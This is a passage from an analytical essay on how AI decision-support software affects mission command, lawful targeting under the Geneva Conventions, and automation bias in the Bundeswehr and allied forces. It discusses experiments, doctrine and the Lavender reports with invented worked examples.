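Software can also reduce a subordinate's freedom even when no general interferes. Its outputs depend on past data and chosen parameters, and Hofstetter and colleagues warn that these outputs may narrow both the reading of the situation and the range of options. Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, described this as a steady movement of choice away from the individual and asked whether it was "fundamentally irreconcilable" with mission command (C4ISRNET, *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield*, 2019).

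This is probably the more serious of the two dangers. A subordinate notices when his general gives him detailed orders, and he can object. If an office at headquarters chooses how the software ranks options, every company commander feels free but receives advice with the same bias. Kott is surely right that command is "always a mix" of centre and edge, but such software can shift the mix towards the centre without anyone having decided that it should.

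### Software in the German command process

*Gedanken zum Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz beim militärischen Führen und Entscheiden* describes what this could look like in the Bundeswehr. Bock, a flotilla admiral, and Schmarsow, a major, write from the perspective of the Bundeswehr's staff college. They want to keep mission command (*Führen mit Auftrag*), which in their view suits operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace better than any other concept. They then go through the army's command process phase by phase.

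They would reduce human involvement most in establishing the situation, where software would recognise and identify what the sensors pick up and offer a first assessment. They argue that neither law nor military need requires a person to supervise this step, and that it is enough if the commander considers the results thoughtfully. During an operation, the software would also forecast problems, for example from rising losses or shrinking supplies. The commander would judge these forecasts himself and could act before the problems occurred.

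In the decision phase, officers today use separate programs for narrow questions. One uses terrain data and the expected direction of attack to map possible positions for the unit's weapons. Staff then transfer the result to the next program by hand. Bock and Schmarsow imagine a connected system in which the officer asks a question at the start and checks a selection of options at the end. If it had too little data, the system would task more sensors by itself. People would still have to judge morale, fighting style and a leader's charisma, and a person would make the final decision.

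The problem arises after the decision, when the software would turn it into a plan for who does what, when, how, where and why. Bock and Schmarsow accept that this planning would no longer be the authentic part of leadership, which would lie in what the commander had first told the software.

This is hard to reconcile with their wish to keep mission command. A commander who drafts by hand has a practical reason to leave out the "how", because writing it for every platoon takes hours. Software can add that detail with almost no effort from the commander, and a subordinate who receives a complete plan will need confidence to treat half of it as optional. Their confidence about the opening phase also seems misplaced. If nobody checks how the software established the situation, the officer chooses among options that don't account for whatever it left out.

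Bock and Schmarsow rightly warn that a fully automatic command process with model solutions would be predictable, so an enemy could prepare for it. Decisions would also be predictable, though less so, if a hundred company commanders all accepted the top suggestion from the same software.

### The mission-logic footnote

In a footnote to K-9000/102, the defence ministry (BMVg) recommends combining AI with mission command by using AI systems according to the logic of a mission (*Auftragslogik*) rather than the logic of an order (*Befehlslogik*). Once a system has started work, its first results should inform the decision on how to proceed. The ministry calls these steps feedback loops.

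The footnote belongs to an annex on risk management, where it explains the need for feedback between users, buyers, developers and suppliers. It is not a tactical rule, and quoting it as the Bundeswehr's doctrine for AI in battle overstates its scope. In military usage, a superior normally gives a mission through an order, so the two are not opposites. The ministry seems to use "the logic of an order" to mean a single instruction that a system carries out to the end without anyone checking along the way.

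This advice is sensible, but the footnote covers only the reporting in mission command and does not mention intent or freedom over means. It also reverses the roles, because in Auftragstaktik the subordinate adapts to the situation and his superior trusts him to do so, whereas here the adapting happens after the system has reported back. The German sentence does not identify who then decides. It could be the officer at the screen in a staff, but it could equally be the supplier in a software project.

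Some parts of a mission order carry over to software. A commander can give the software an aim and limits and require it to report. For weapons with autonomous functions, the ministry already wants people to set the aim, target types, duration and area of a mission in advance, which resembles the goal and time frame of a mission order.

Shared understanding is harder to transfer. *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence* (Fazekas, 2023) lists it among the principles mission command needs to work fully, along with mutual trust, clear intent, decentralised execution and timely decisions. John Boyd, the American air force colonel whose theory of decision speed Hofstetter and colleagues use, thought the secret of the German system was what people left unsaid. A company commander who has trained with his battalion commander for two years knows which risks his superior accepts and which he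 hates. A modern language model can read the intent in an order and may infer a good deal from it, but the officer cannot assume that it has filled the gaps as his superior would.

Boyd also compared the German mission to a contract, in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to give him wide freedom. Software does not make such an agreement, and it has no loyalty to guide it when its instructions don't cover a situation. Hofstetter and colleagues point out that a court can punish a commander for his mistakes but cannot punish a robot. They add that people misunderstand and break orders too. Even so, a superior can give a human subordinate freedom partly because the subordinate will have to answer for how he used it.

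The duty to depart from the task does not transfer to software either, at least for now. A good subordinate changes his task in order to keep the aim. The BMVg's list of risks includes a system that changes its aim unnoticed or by accident, and from outside the two can look alike. A commander can ask the subordinate for his reasons and knows him well enough to judge the answer. With software, he would need evidence from tests that it departs from its instructions only when the intent requires it.

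### A strike that fits the task

The company commander at the river asks his software how to carry out his written task. It ranks three options by their chance of stopping the enemy from crossing at the bridge. The figures are invented, but we will assume they are accurate.

| Option | Chance of stopping the crossing | Chance that the bridge is then usable at 06:00 | Chance of meeting the intent |
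|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the bridge with artillery | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Mine the bridge and its approach | 85% | 70% | about 60% |
| Dig in on the near bank | 80% | 90% | 72% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The software recommends the artillery strike, which fits the task perfectly but would wreck the counterattack, because the brigade needs the bridge in the morning. Nobody wrote down that the bridge was needed, since any officer in the battalion would have known it.

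A company commander who remembers the intent will reject the strike. But suppose the software displays only options with at least an 85 percent chance of fulfilling the task. He sees only the strike and the mines, and uses his judgement well in choosing the mines, which have about a 60 percent chance of achieving his superior's intent. Digging in would have had a 72 percent chance, but the software did not display it. He could have thought of it without help, and he is more likely to do so if he sketches his own plan before he looks at the screen.

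Feedback loops help when the first results of an action leave time to correct it, as in a search by drone. They would not have saved the bridge, because the strike would destroy it immediately. The commander has to give the software his intent beforehand, by specifying that the bridge must carry vehicles at 06:00. With that condition added, the software ranks digging in first. The commander should also be able to call up the options it discarded.

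At 02:00 a farmer tells a patrol that the enemy column has turned towards the ford in the north, where the forest hides it from the drones. The software still recommends holding the bridge with the whole company, because the task names the bridge and no sensor has detected anything at the ford. The patrol leader has spoken to the farmer and believes him. The company commander leaves one platoon at the bridge, sends two to the ford and reports what he has done. If he is wrong and the enemy crosses at the bridge, he will have to answer for it.

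Meanwhile the battalion commander sees on the shared map that two platoons are leaving their positions. If he practises mission command, he reads the report or asks why they are moving. He orders them back within a minute if he trusts the map, although he knows less about the ford than the company commander does.

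## What judgement means in a targeting decision

The two commanders at the river had to decide where to put their own troops. A decision to attack also affects people outside the chain of command, many of whom the law of armed conflict protects. Dorsey and Bo (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that legal scholars have written far more about autonomous weapons than about software that helps people choose targets. Yet this software can influence a strike from the first search for targets to the final damage report.

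### A planned strike, step by step

In a deliberate strike, a staff selects and prepares the target in advance, while in a dynamic strike it reacts to a target that appears during the fighting. The United States and NATO both divide targeting into six phases, which can overlap and repeat. Suppose, two days before the counterattack across the river, the division wants to stop enemy rockets from hitting the bridge.

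In the first phase, the division commander sets the aim by deciding what effect he wants and what he is unwilling to destroy for it. Software could run war games or forecast where the rockets will come from, although *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes real support at this level as more hoped for than practised. If the commander wants no rockets to hit the bridge between 06:00 and noon, his staff can consider blocking a road. But if his aim is to destroy as many launchers and depots as possible, the software will rank every later option by how many it would destroy.

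The staff then looks for targets, and software flags a furniture warehouse on the edge of a town as a probable rocket depot. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats processing intelligence and nominating targets as separate uses with separate problems. A program that reports twelve lorries at the warehouse overnight has processed intelligence, while one that puts the warehouse third on a target list has nominated it. A person still has to decide whether the building is a lawful target. By then the flag has influenced the search for evidence, because the staff sent its drone to the warehouse and has hours of video of that building but none of the sawmill next door, where the rockets may be.

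In the third phase, officers match weapons to targets. In *Wars without LAWS* (2022), a paper from a Bundeswehr research institute, Klaus expects AI to calculate the best time, aim point, weapon and fuze setting for an attack. For the warehouse, it might estimate that a bomb would kill two civilians at 03:00 and eleven at noon. An officer has to decide which options to consider, including a raid on foot or no attack. Both the estimate and the case for attacking depend on what is in the building. There is no reason to attack it if it is full of furniture. If it is full of rockets, secondary explosions may cause most of the deaths, and Dorsey points out in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) that models of civilian harm often omit such explosions.

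The commander now decides whether to approve the strike, usually with a legal adviser, and the staff assigns an aircraft. Software can summarise the file, which contains a label ("depot"), a casualty estimate and a recommended bomb. The software assumed the label was right when it produced the estimate and the recommendation, so the three items are not independent support for the strike, even though they fit together well. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025, warns that an error in one system can cascade through a whole planning process in this way.

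During the attack, software can track the scene and alert the crew if a bus stops outside the warehouse. The crew must call off the strike if it becomes apparent that the warehouse is not a military target or that the civilian harm would be excessive. But their display shows a box marked "depot" around the warehouse, and this label will probably make two men carrying a long crate look more like soldiers to them.

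After a strike, software can compare images and measure the damage, but a person has to find out whether the rocket fire stopped and who died. If staff record "depot destroyed" because the roof collapsed, and developers later train the software on that record, the training data will label a mistaken strike as a confirmed success. Dorsey wants armies to measure the same kinds of civilian harm before and after each strike, which would at least show them how wrong their estimates were.

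### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three duties govern the strike on the warehouse. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, sets them out.

Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If doubt remains about a building that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, attackers must presume it is civilian.

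Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule concerns expected harm and advantage, so a commander who reasonably expected two deaths has not broken it just because ten people died. The standard is what a reasonable military commander would have judged with the information available at the time.

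The rule on precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons, methods and times that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Dorsey treats proportionality as a last safeguard that applies only to the harm remaining after all feasible precautions. On this reading, bombing the warehouse at noon can be unlawful even if eleven deaths would not be excessive, because the attackers could just as well have waited until 03:00.

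Each duty mixes questions of fact with questions of value:

| Duty | What software can estimate | What a person has to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether the lorries carry rockets | Whether destroying the warehouse now offers a definite military advantage |
| Proportionality | How many people will be within 200 metres at 03:00 | Whether the expected harm is excessive |
| Precautions | How many fewer people a smaller bomb would kill | Whether waiting is feasible, given the danger to the brigade |

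A classifier, software that sorts inputs into categories, can estimate the answers in the middle column because someone could in principle check them. A soldier could open the warehouse and look for rockets, but could not check in the same way whether two deaths are excessive.

For some targets, recognition settles most of the legal question. An enemy tank is a military objective by its nature, so an officer who knows that an object is a tank has little left to decide about distinction. It is much harder to decide whether a person is a lawful target. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that flag someone as a possible target because his pattern of life resembles that of suspected fighters. A baker who delivers to a barracks every morning may have much the same phone record as a soldier who lives there. The software can measure the resemblance, but the law sets no percentage at which doubt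 ends. Whoever sets the minimum score for a flag therefore judges how much doubt is acceptable, perhaps months before the strike and without knowing the town.

### Can software compute proportionality?

Some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and the ICRC accepts such estimates as one source of information for the commander. The dispute is about the comparison that follows. To compute it, an army would need a rule such as this:

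attack only if H ≤ k × A

Here H is the expected civilian harm, A the expected military advantage, and k the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Software can estimate parts of H, but somebody has to choose a common unit for a death, a lost leg and a broken water pump. A also needs a unit, and it is hard to find one that covers both reduced traffic on a bridge and a captured hill. The biggest problem is k, because no data set contains its correct value. Developers could infer it from past strikes, but if earlier commanders were too permissive, the software would consistently be too permissive as well.

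A defender of computation could reply that commanders already apply some value of k, whether or not they write it down. Anyone who accepts two expected deaths for the depot and refuses eleven has set a limit somewhere between the two. If the army published its value of k, lawyers and members of parliament could inspect it, and two brigades would treat the same town alike. The legal standard also refers to what a reasonable commander would conclude, so past decisions by good commanders are relevant evidence.

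This is a serious argument for consistency, but it does not produce a usable k. The commander set his limit for one depot on one morning. A day after the counterattack, the same rockets matter less, and two deaths may be excessive. An army could add terms for timing, the enemy's reserves and the town's only hospital, but somebody would have to choose a weight for each. Publishing those weights might be useful, but choosing them would still be an evaluation, made by someone who had not seen the case.

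American forces have used a much simpler number, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which set how many expected civilian deaths a commander could accept before he needed approval from above. Some values were zero and others were reportedly thirty. The Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. The value determined who had to decide and did not define lawful harm, but Dorsey argues that it anchored commanders' thinking, so that harm below the limit came to seem acceptable. She traces this reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War, when the Hamlet Evaluation System scored control over villages and officials manipulated the data. Her history makes the anchoring effect plausible, though it does not measure how much a number affects a commander's decision.

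A precise estimate can also leave out harm that the law requires commanders to consider. Proportionality and precautions cover foreseeable harm that is indirect, cumulative or systemic, as the legal researcher Geairon (2026) stresses in a post for the ICRC's blog. If the bomb cuts the power line to a pumping station, the town loses its water and people may fall ill weeks later. The figure of two deaths at 03:00 does not include this harm. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that states may come to substitute probabilities for legal assessment, which would gradually weaken protection for civilians.

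Critics of computation give two kinds of reasons, and better software weakens only one. Dorsey argues partly from the limits of language models, which in the studies she cites often miss subtle meanings that depend on context. Models are improving quickly, so this point may not hold for long. She also argues that the law expects a commander to reason in good faith about the case in front of him. HLS PILAC's *AI for Humanitarian Activities* (2026), from a Harvard Law School programme on armed conflict, starts from the similar premise that the law gives duties to people, not machines, and examines whether the responsible person can still perform the mental tasks the law requires. A commander who adopts a computed verdict without weighing the harm himself has not performed them, however good the verdict is. He can use the estimate of H, preferably with its range and a list of what it omits,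 but he has to be able to explain in his own words why the harm is not excessive.

### Checking 48 flags

How carefully an officer can weigh a decision depends heavily on how many objects the software flags and how much time he has for each. In an invented example, a staff watches 1,000 objects in and around a town, and 20 of them are lawful targets. The software correctly flags 19 of the 20 (95 percent) and wrongly flags about 29 of the other 980 (3 percent). The officer therefore receives about 48 flags, of which about 40 percent are correct.

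At 30 minutes a flag, he needs 24 hours, or three officers need eight hours each. In half an hour, he can open the original images behind the label, compare them with last week's and find out whether lorries came to the warehouse before the war. He can also look for nearby schools and clinics, call the unit closest to the town and ask for another drone flight, although he may have to wait for its pictures.

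If he spends one minute on each flag, he finishes in 48 minutes. In that minute he can read the label and the score, look at one picture, and compare the coordinates with a list of protected sites. These checks would catch a flag on a playground but would not show what is inside a warehouse, so for most buildings he has checked only that the proposal contains no obvious blunder.

If he approves every flag, about 29 of his 48 targets are unlawful. If the one-minute look catches half of the false flags and he keeps all the correct ones, about 15 of the remaining 34 are unlawful. For 19 out of 20 approved targets to be lawful, he has to reject about 28 of the 29 false flags and keep every correct one. At these rates he has to do most of the work of distinction himself, although an army may have bought the software to save that work.

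The share of correct flags also depends on where the software is used. Over an armoured column in open country, 500 of 1,000 objects might be lawful targets. With the same error rates, the software would produce 475 correct flags and 15 wrong ones, so 97 percent would be correct. An officer who learned to trust it there would trust the same software far too much in the town.

If a check takes 24 hours, some launchers will have driven away by the time it is finished. The army can assign more officers, accept fewer strikes, or raise the minimum score, although a higher minimum reduces false flags at the expense of missing more launchers. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, a commentary based on open-source reporting, claims that a few people can now finish in minutes work that once took a large staff weeks. The time saved is welcome if those weeks went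 into copying coordinates from one program to another, but if they went into checking, the army has given up part of its judgement.

### Five conditions for judgement

Human judgement in a targeting decision means that a person weighs the facts, law and values before deciding. Officers need access to the underlying evidence, because they cannot weigh the facts if they see only a label. They also need time to weigh that evidence and the competence to apply law and values to what they find. Their judgement can change the outcome only if they have a real alternative and the authority to say no.

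An inspector could test all of this without reading anyone's mind:

| Condition | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Access to the underlying evidence | Pick ten approvals at random and ask the officer to open the original images and reports |
| Time | Compare the minutes logged per flag with what trained officers needed in an exercise |
| Competence | Plant known false targets in an exercise and count how many he rejects |
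| A real alternative | Find out whether he could wait, ask for another drone flight or choose a different target |
| Authority to say no | Look up recent refusals and what happened to the officers afterwards |

The ICRC similarly wants designers to build interfaces that let users challenge an output and see how old the underlying data are, without giving them more information than they can engage with. Metis' *Künstliche Intelligenz in Streitkräften* (2024), a study from the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, describes what happens when the conditions fail. It calls the result a "minotaur", a human body with a machine for a head. The officer approves attacks every few seconds or minutes and no longer grasps why, what, whom, where, when and with what he is attacking. These six questions make a good spot check. An officer who cannot answer them for a target he approved an hour ago has probably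 not judged it, even if the log shows he spent half an hour on it.

The inspector can also learn from how often the officer rejects flags, if separate tests have shown how often the software is wrong. In the invented town, a careful officer should reject about 29 of 48 flags. If he approves 46, he is almost certainly not checking them. For the armoured column, it would be reasonable to approve nearly every flag.

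One person does not have to meet all five conditions. In a staff, an analyst may understand the images, a lawyer may know the rules, and only the commander may have the authority to refuse. This works if the commander can question the other two and they can delay the strike. An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, defends the Israeli army's use of AI by pointing to such a division of labour. According to the article, the army confines the systems to gathering intelligence at an early stage, and later stages include corroboration and review by legal advisers. Reports from Gaza dispute how this worked in practice. Even if the army followed this procedure, the defence depends on what the later reviewers look at, because corroboration from the same software would only show that the software is consistent with itself.

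Guyot and Moyes (2026), writing for the campaigning organisation Article 36, take a stricter view. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, they want states to stop using AI systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. The five conditions would permit a recommendation that an officer can check, and does check, before deciding. A halt would be easier to verify, since an inspector would only need to establish whether the software proposes targets, but it would also rule out uses that might protect civilians.

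### Would officers judge better without software?

Officers without such software often fail these tests too. Klaus argues that many recent strikes with disproportionate civilian harm resulted from human failure, and that software does not tire, panic or hate. Metis adds that a commander's personal preferences can distort the options his staff prepares, and that software could compare them more systematically. Forty years ago, a brigade commander might have approved a target at four in the morning based on a one-page summary. He would have had very little time and no access to the evidence, and perhaps nobody on his staff would have dared to object.

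He did not judge the target properly by the five conditions. The objection is therefore right that a targeting standard must apply to paper files as well as screens, but that does not allow an army to drop the standard when it buys software. Klaus does not compare the failed strikes with similar ones that officers planned with AI. An officer approves those as well, so an investigator could also attribute their failures to human error. Klaus himself warns that users may stop questioning the software and lose the skill to do so.

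A fair comparison is between the same staff with and without the software. Suppose that analysts working by hand find only 10 of the town's 20 lawful targets and, after all their checks, still propose 8 wrong ones. With the software and a half-hour check that catches 27 of the 29 false flags, they propose 19 correct targets and 2 wrong ones, which is better on both counts. With a one-minute check that catches half of the false flags, they propose the same 19 correct targets but about 15 wrong ones, nearly twice as many as by hand. The software can make the staff's targeting more or less lawful, depending on whether the army uses the time it saves for checking or for more strikes.

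An army could also use software to look for reasons not to strike. The ICRC suggests tools that recognise civilians or protective emblems and alert forces to them. At the warehouse, such a tool might look for signs that customers still collect furniture there. Its false alarms would delay the officer and might cause him or her to miss a lawful target, whereas a false alarm from the target finder can lead to the deaths of the people inside. But the tool would fail to detect some civilians, so the staff would have to train officers not to treat the absence of an alert as proof that the building is empty.

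## How people use machine advice under pressure

In the invented town, the same software made targeting better or worse depending on how carefully an officer checked its output. Armies now have strong reasons to check quickly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using the Maven Smart System, American target-finding software, performed about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the American war against Iran, the software reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. Each remaining person may then have more proposals to judge and less time for each.

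### Too much trust, too little trust and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept machine advice without checking it adequately. It leads to errors of commission, in which a user acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a user fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an officer makes an error of omission when he never looks at a sawmill because his software flagged only the warehouse next door.

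Over-reliance on automation contributed to two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003, which killed three people in total. The missiles' automated tracking and identification failed, and the established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, so automation bias explains only part of them.

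The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject machine advice despite evidence that it is reliable. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement. Training officers only to doubt machine advice could therefore also lead to deaths.

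A person who lets software do a task for months gradually loses skill at it (deskilling), and may then be unable to check the software even if he wants to.

More accurate software can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An army may still do better with the more accurate system. Suppose one system is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its users catch half of the errors, which leaves 5 percent. A second system is wrong in 2 percent of cases, but its users have relaxed and catch only a tenth of the errors, which leaves 1.8 percent. The second system does less harm, but its users contribute almost nothing to that result, and they will probably notice late if it starts to fail in a new theatre of war.

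### Soldiers with and without an AI search tool

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested AI support on soldiers at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich. They recruited 30 active-duty students from a master's programme in intelligence and security studies and excluded one for technical reasons.

The participants had 30 minutes to brief an imaginary military leader on the poison gas attack of 4 April 2017 in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Everyone worked from the same 50 news articles, which all contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", though only about a third were directly useful. Fourteen participants could ask questions of a search tool based on a language model, read automatic summaries, and see names, places and dates highlighted. The other 15 used the same interface with an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced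 military analysts also did the task, without AI or a time limit, and their answers defined what counted as correct.

On average, the group with AI scored more than six and a half points higher. It did better mainly on questions with short factual answers. On questions that needed an argument, the difference was not statistically significant, but with 29 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In the last five minutes, the participants rated how likely various claims were. The AI group's ratings were closer to the experts' overall, but the group was no more confident in its assessments than the control group. That is mildly reassuring, since a tool that raised confidence more than accuracy would be dangerous.

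Two trick questions in the experiment by Nitzl and colleagues come closest to testing automation bias. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The right answer to both was "none". The AI search answered both wrongly because the model always found some passage that might fit the question. This shows how the tool could mislead a soldier, but Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many participants copied the wrong answers.

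Three participants had planned to use the highlighted names to find relevant articles but gave up when they saw that the software had labelled people as places. A wrong but plausible answer with a reference attached is much harder to notice than these obvious errors.

Nitzl and colleagues also infer that AI saves time, partly because the experts needed 3 hours and 49 minutes on average and the AI group took only 30 minutes. This comparison is weak because the AI group and the control group both had to stop after 30 minutes. The participants with AI believed that it could speed up analysis, and they may be right, but the experiment measured how much they achieved in a fixed time.

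The experiment used one scenario and only text sources, and its participants were students rather than experienced analysts. One of the four authors works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, though the article declares no conflict of interest. The scoring may also have understated the tool's benefit, since the experts' answers defined the maximum score and participants could not get credit for finding more than the experts did.

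### Who changes an answer, and why

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people defer to a machine by recording their answers before and after its advice. Their experiment, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide, from features of the wings and tail, whether each belonged to their own military or the enemy's. A team member then recommended an answer, and they could keep their own or change it. The experimenters described this team member as an AI algorithm in some rounds and as a human analyst in others. They decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

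People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background changed their answer 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. People with some background have learned enough to trust AI but not enough to see when it might fail.

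Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice (summary statistics) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer, aid described as well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
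| Changed answer, aid described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer, advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The last four rows come from a comparison of the experimental conditions. The overall rates in that comparison are lower, at 6.5 percent for the cadets and 11.6 percent for the public. By either measure, the cadets changed their answers roughly 60 percent as often as the public did.

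Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI matches its merits more closely than their civilian peers' trust does. They think West Point's training probably helps but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also warier of AI and, on balance, disagreed that it is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation, that the cadets may have kept their answers because they were better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52 percent, barely better than guessing between friend and enemy, so they had almost nothing to lose by taking advice. A cadet who is right 77 percent of the time should change his answer only if he thinks the aid does better than that. The raw comparison of rates does not adjust for this difference in skill. The public also answered in 2022, before chatbots became common. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets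 whom the course director invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject.

The aid was described to the cadets either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often with the first description, and it made little difference whether the advice came from a person or a machine. Kahn and colleagues welcome this as a response to signs that confidence is justified, and a tested system usually does deserve more trust. But in this experiment the description had no bearing on accuracy, because chance decided whether the advice was right in both cases. Trusting test records protects officers only if the records are true, and officers who trust them are the easiest to mislead if a supplier exaggerates.

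These experiments provide weaker evidence about time pressure than their short deadlines suggest. In the nine-country survey, people gave way to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. However, Horowitz and Kahn combined the shorter deadline and the more heavily obscured pictures in one measure of difficulty, so the deadline's share of the effect is unknown. The deadline also applied to participants making their own identification, which is a different task from that of an officer who has seconds to approve a finished proposal.

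The participants also knew that no real aircraft was in danger. No commander was waiting for them, and they did not have to live with the consequences of a mistake. The Munich and West Point experiments tested how soldiers answer questions of fact. No one in either experiment had to decide whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive, so the results do not show how officers use machine advice in the part of targeting that depends most on values.

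### What the reports on Lavender can establish

Evidence from a real war is more directly relevant but harder to check. In Gaza, the Israeli army has used a decision-support system called Lavender to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Kahn and colleagues summarise early press reports that operators had only seconds to decide whether to strike a target generated by Lavender, but they think these reports were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 report by Dwoskin, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted, that is, to Israel's rules of engagement. Their remark is a footnote in a paper on a different subject and does not settle the matter. The later reviews described in the *JUSTICE* article, if the army carried them out, would also contradict the claim that operators approved strikes in seconds.

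If several soldiers who used a system independently describe the same hurried routine, the routine probably existed, at least in their unit and for some time. Soldiers can also report what their superiors told them and what happened to people who objected. An official description of the procedure cannot refute their accounts, since it sets out what people should do.

However, a soldier at one point in a long process may not know what others checked before or after him. When he spends a few seconds on a name, he might not be able to tell whether an analyst had studied it for a day or nobody had studied it at all. He also cannot know the error rate unless somebody has investigated a proper sample of targets. Even then, the rate must be defined, because the share of flags that are wrong can be far higher than the share of civilians wrongly flagged, as in the invented town.

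The two explanations call for different remedies. If operators approved targets too quickly, the army needs more operators or fewer targets. If commanders had accepted a low level of confidence in advance, more time at the screen would help much less, since even a diligent operator would be applying too loose a standard. Both could be true. The army could clarify much of this by giving an independent investigator the system's logs, with the time spent on each target, the number of refusals, the minimum scores and the later findings about who had died. Without such records, the Lavender reports are a serious warning about what can happen, but they do not show how often officers fail to exercise judgement.

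### Training rules and the ministry's list of user risks

The German defence ministry's answer to these problems starts with training. In K-9000/102, the ministry plans a basic AI course for everyone with access to the Bundeswehr's IT system, which should take little time and effort. People who regularly use AI and let its results influence decisions get a longer course on the limits of the technology, bias, responsibility and international humanitarian law. Those whose post involves a particular AI system must be able to evaluate its results critically. Leaders should learn to permit AI, limit it and answer for its use, including how to insist that their staff do without it.

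The nine-country survey gives some reason to worry about the short course. If a little knowledge makes people more trusting, an hour of e-learning could move a sceptical beginner towards the level of knowledge at which trust peaks. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course, so this is only a possibility. The Bundeswehr could test it by giving recruits the aircraft task before and after the course.

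The BMVg also lists eight risks that arise from users:

- excessive trust
- handing off or diffusing responsibility
- loss of skill
- loss of freedom to decide
- wrong or manipulated inputs
- unethical use
- results that are hard to explain
- a lack of digital skills

The ministry's list has no separate entry for rejecting good advice, the error the crew of the Vincennes made. However, the ministry presents the list as examples only, and the entry on excessive trust does ask users to understand the benefits of decision aids as well as their limits.

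### Do plausibility checks and neutral displays work?

The plausibility check that K-9000/102 requires catches errors that look wrong, such as a person labelled as a place. It is much weaker against the false answers to the trick questions, which sounded reasonable and came with references. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now often take this form. To catch them, the user has to open the source and see whether it supports the answer. The Munich tool let users do this, but the experiment did not compare participants who opened the sources with those who relied on the summary, so it does not provide an estimate of how many errors a plausibility check prevents.

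An explanation from the software may not help. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti (2025) in support of designs that make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. But explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An officer who reads "launcher, because of shape and heat" may feel that he has checked the software's claim when he has only read a longer version of it.

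The ministry also rules out manipulative output formats and suggestive wording. This rule appears in the entry on loss of freedom to decide, within a list of example risks, so it is unclear how strictly it binds an engineer or a buyer. The West Point experiment comes closest to testing it. One sentence about testing, unrelated to whether the advice was right, nearly doubled the rate at which cadets changed their answers. This supports the ministry's concern about wording, but the experiment did not test colours, rankings or numerical confidence scores.

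It also shows why the rule is hard to apply. An officer needs to know whether the phrase "extensively tested" is true and therefore useful, or empty and therefore suggestive. A workable version of the rule would allow only statements that the test record supports, for example that the system was right in 61 of its last 100 flags in towns. An engineer could build a display to that rule, and an inspector could check it.

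### Practising without AI

The German defence ministry (BMVg) requires regular practice without AI in critical areas, and wants the armed forces to develop and train alternative procedures for when the software or its network fails. The three experiments cannot show whether such training preserves skill. Skills fade over months, but the Munich task lasted half an hour and the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes.

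Soldiers in the Munich control group scored lower without the AI functions, although they had never come to depend on them. This gives a hint of how an outage would affect performance. A staff that had used the tool every day for two years would probably do even worse. To test whether practising without AI helps, the Bundeswehr could have some staffs train without it one day a month, leave others on their normal schedule, and switch the software off for everyone in an exercise a year later.

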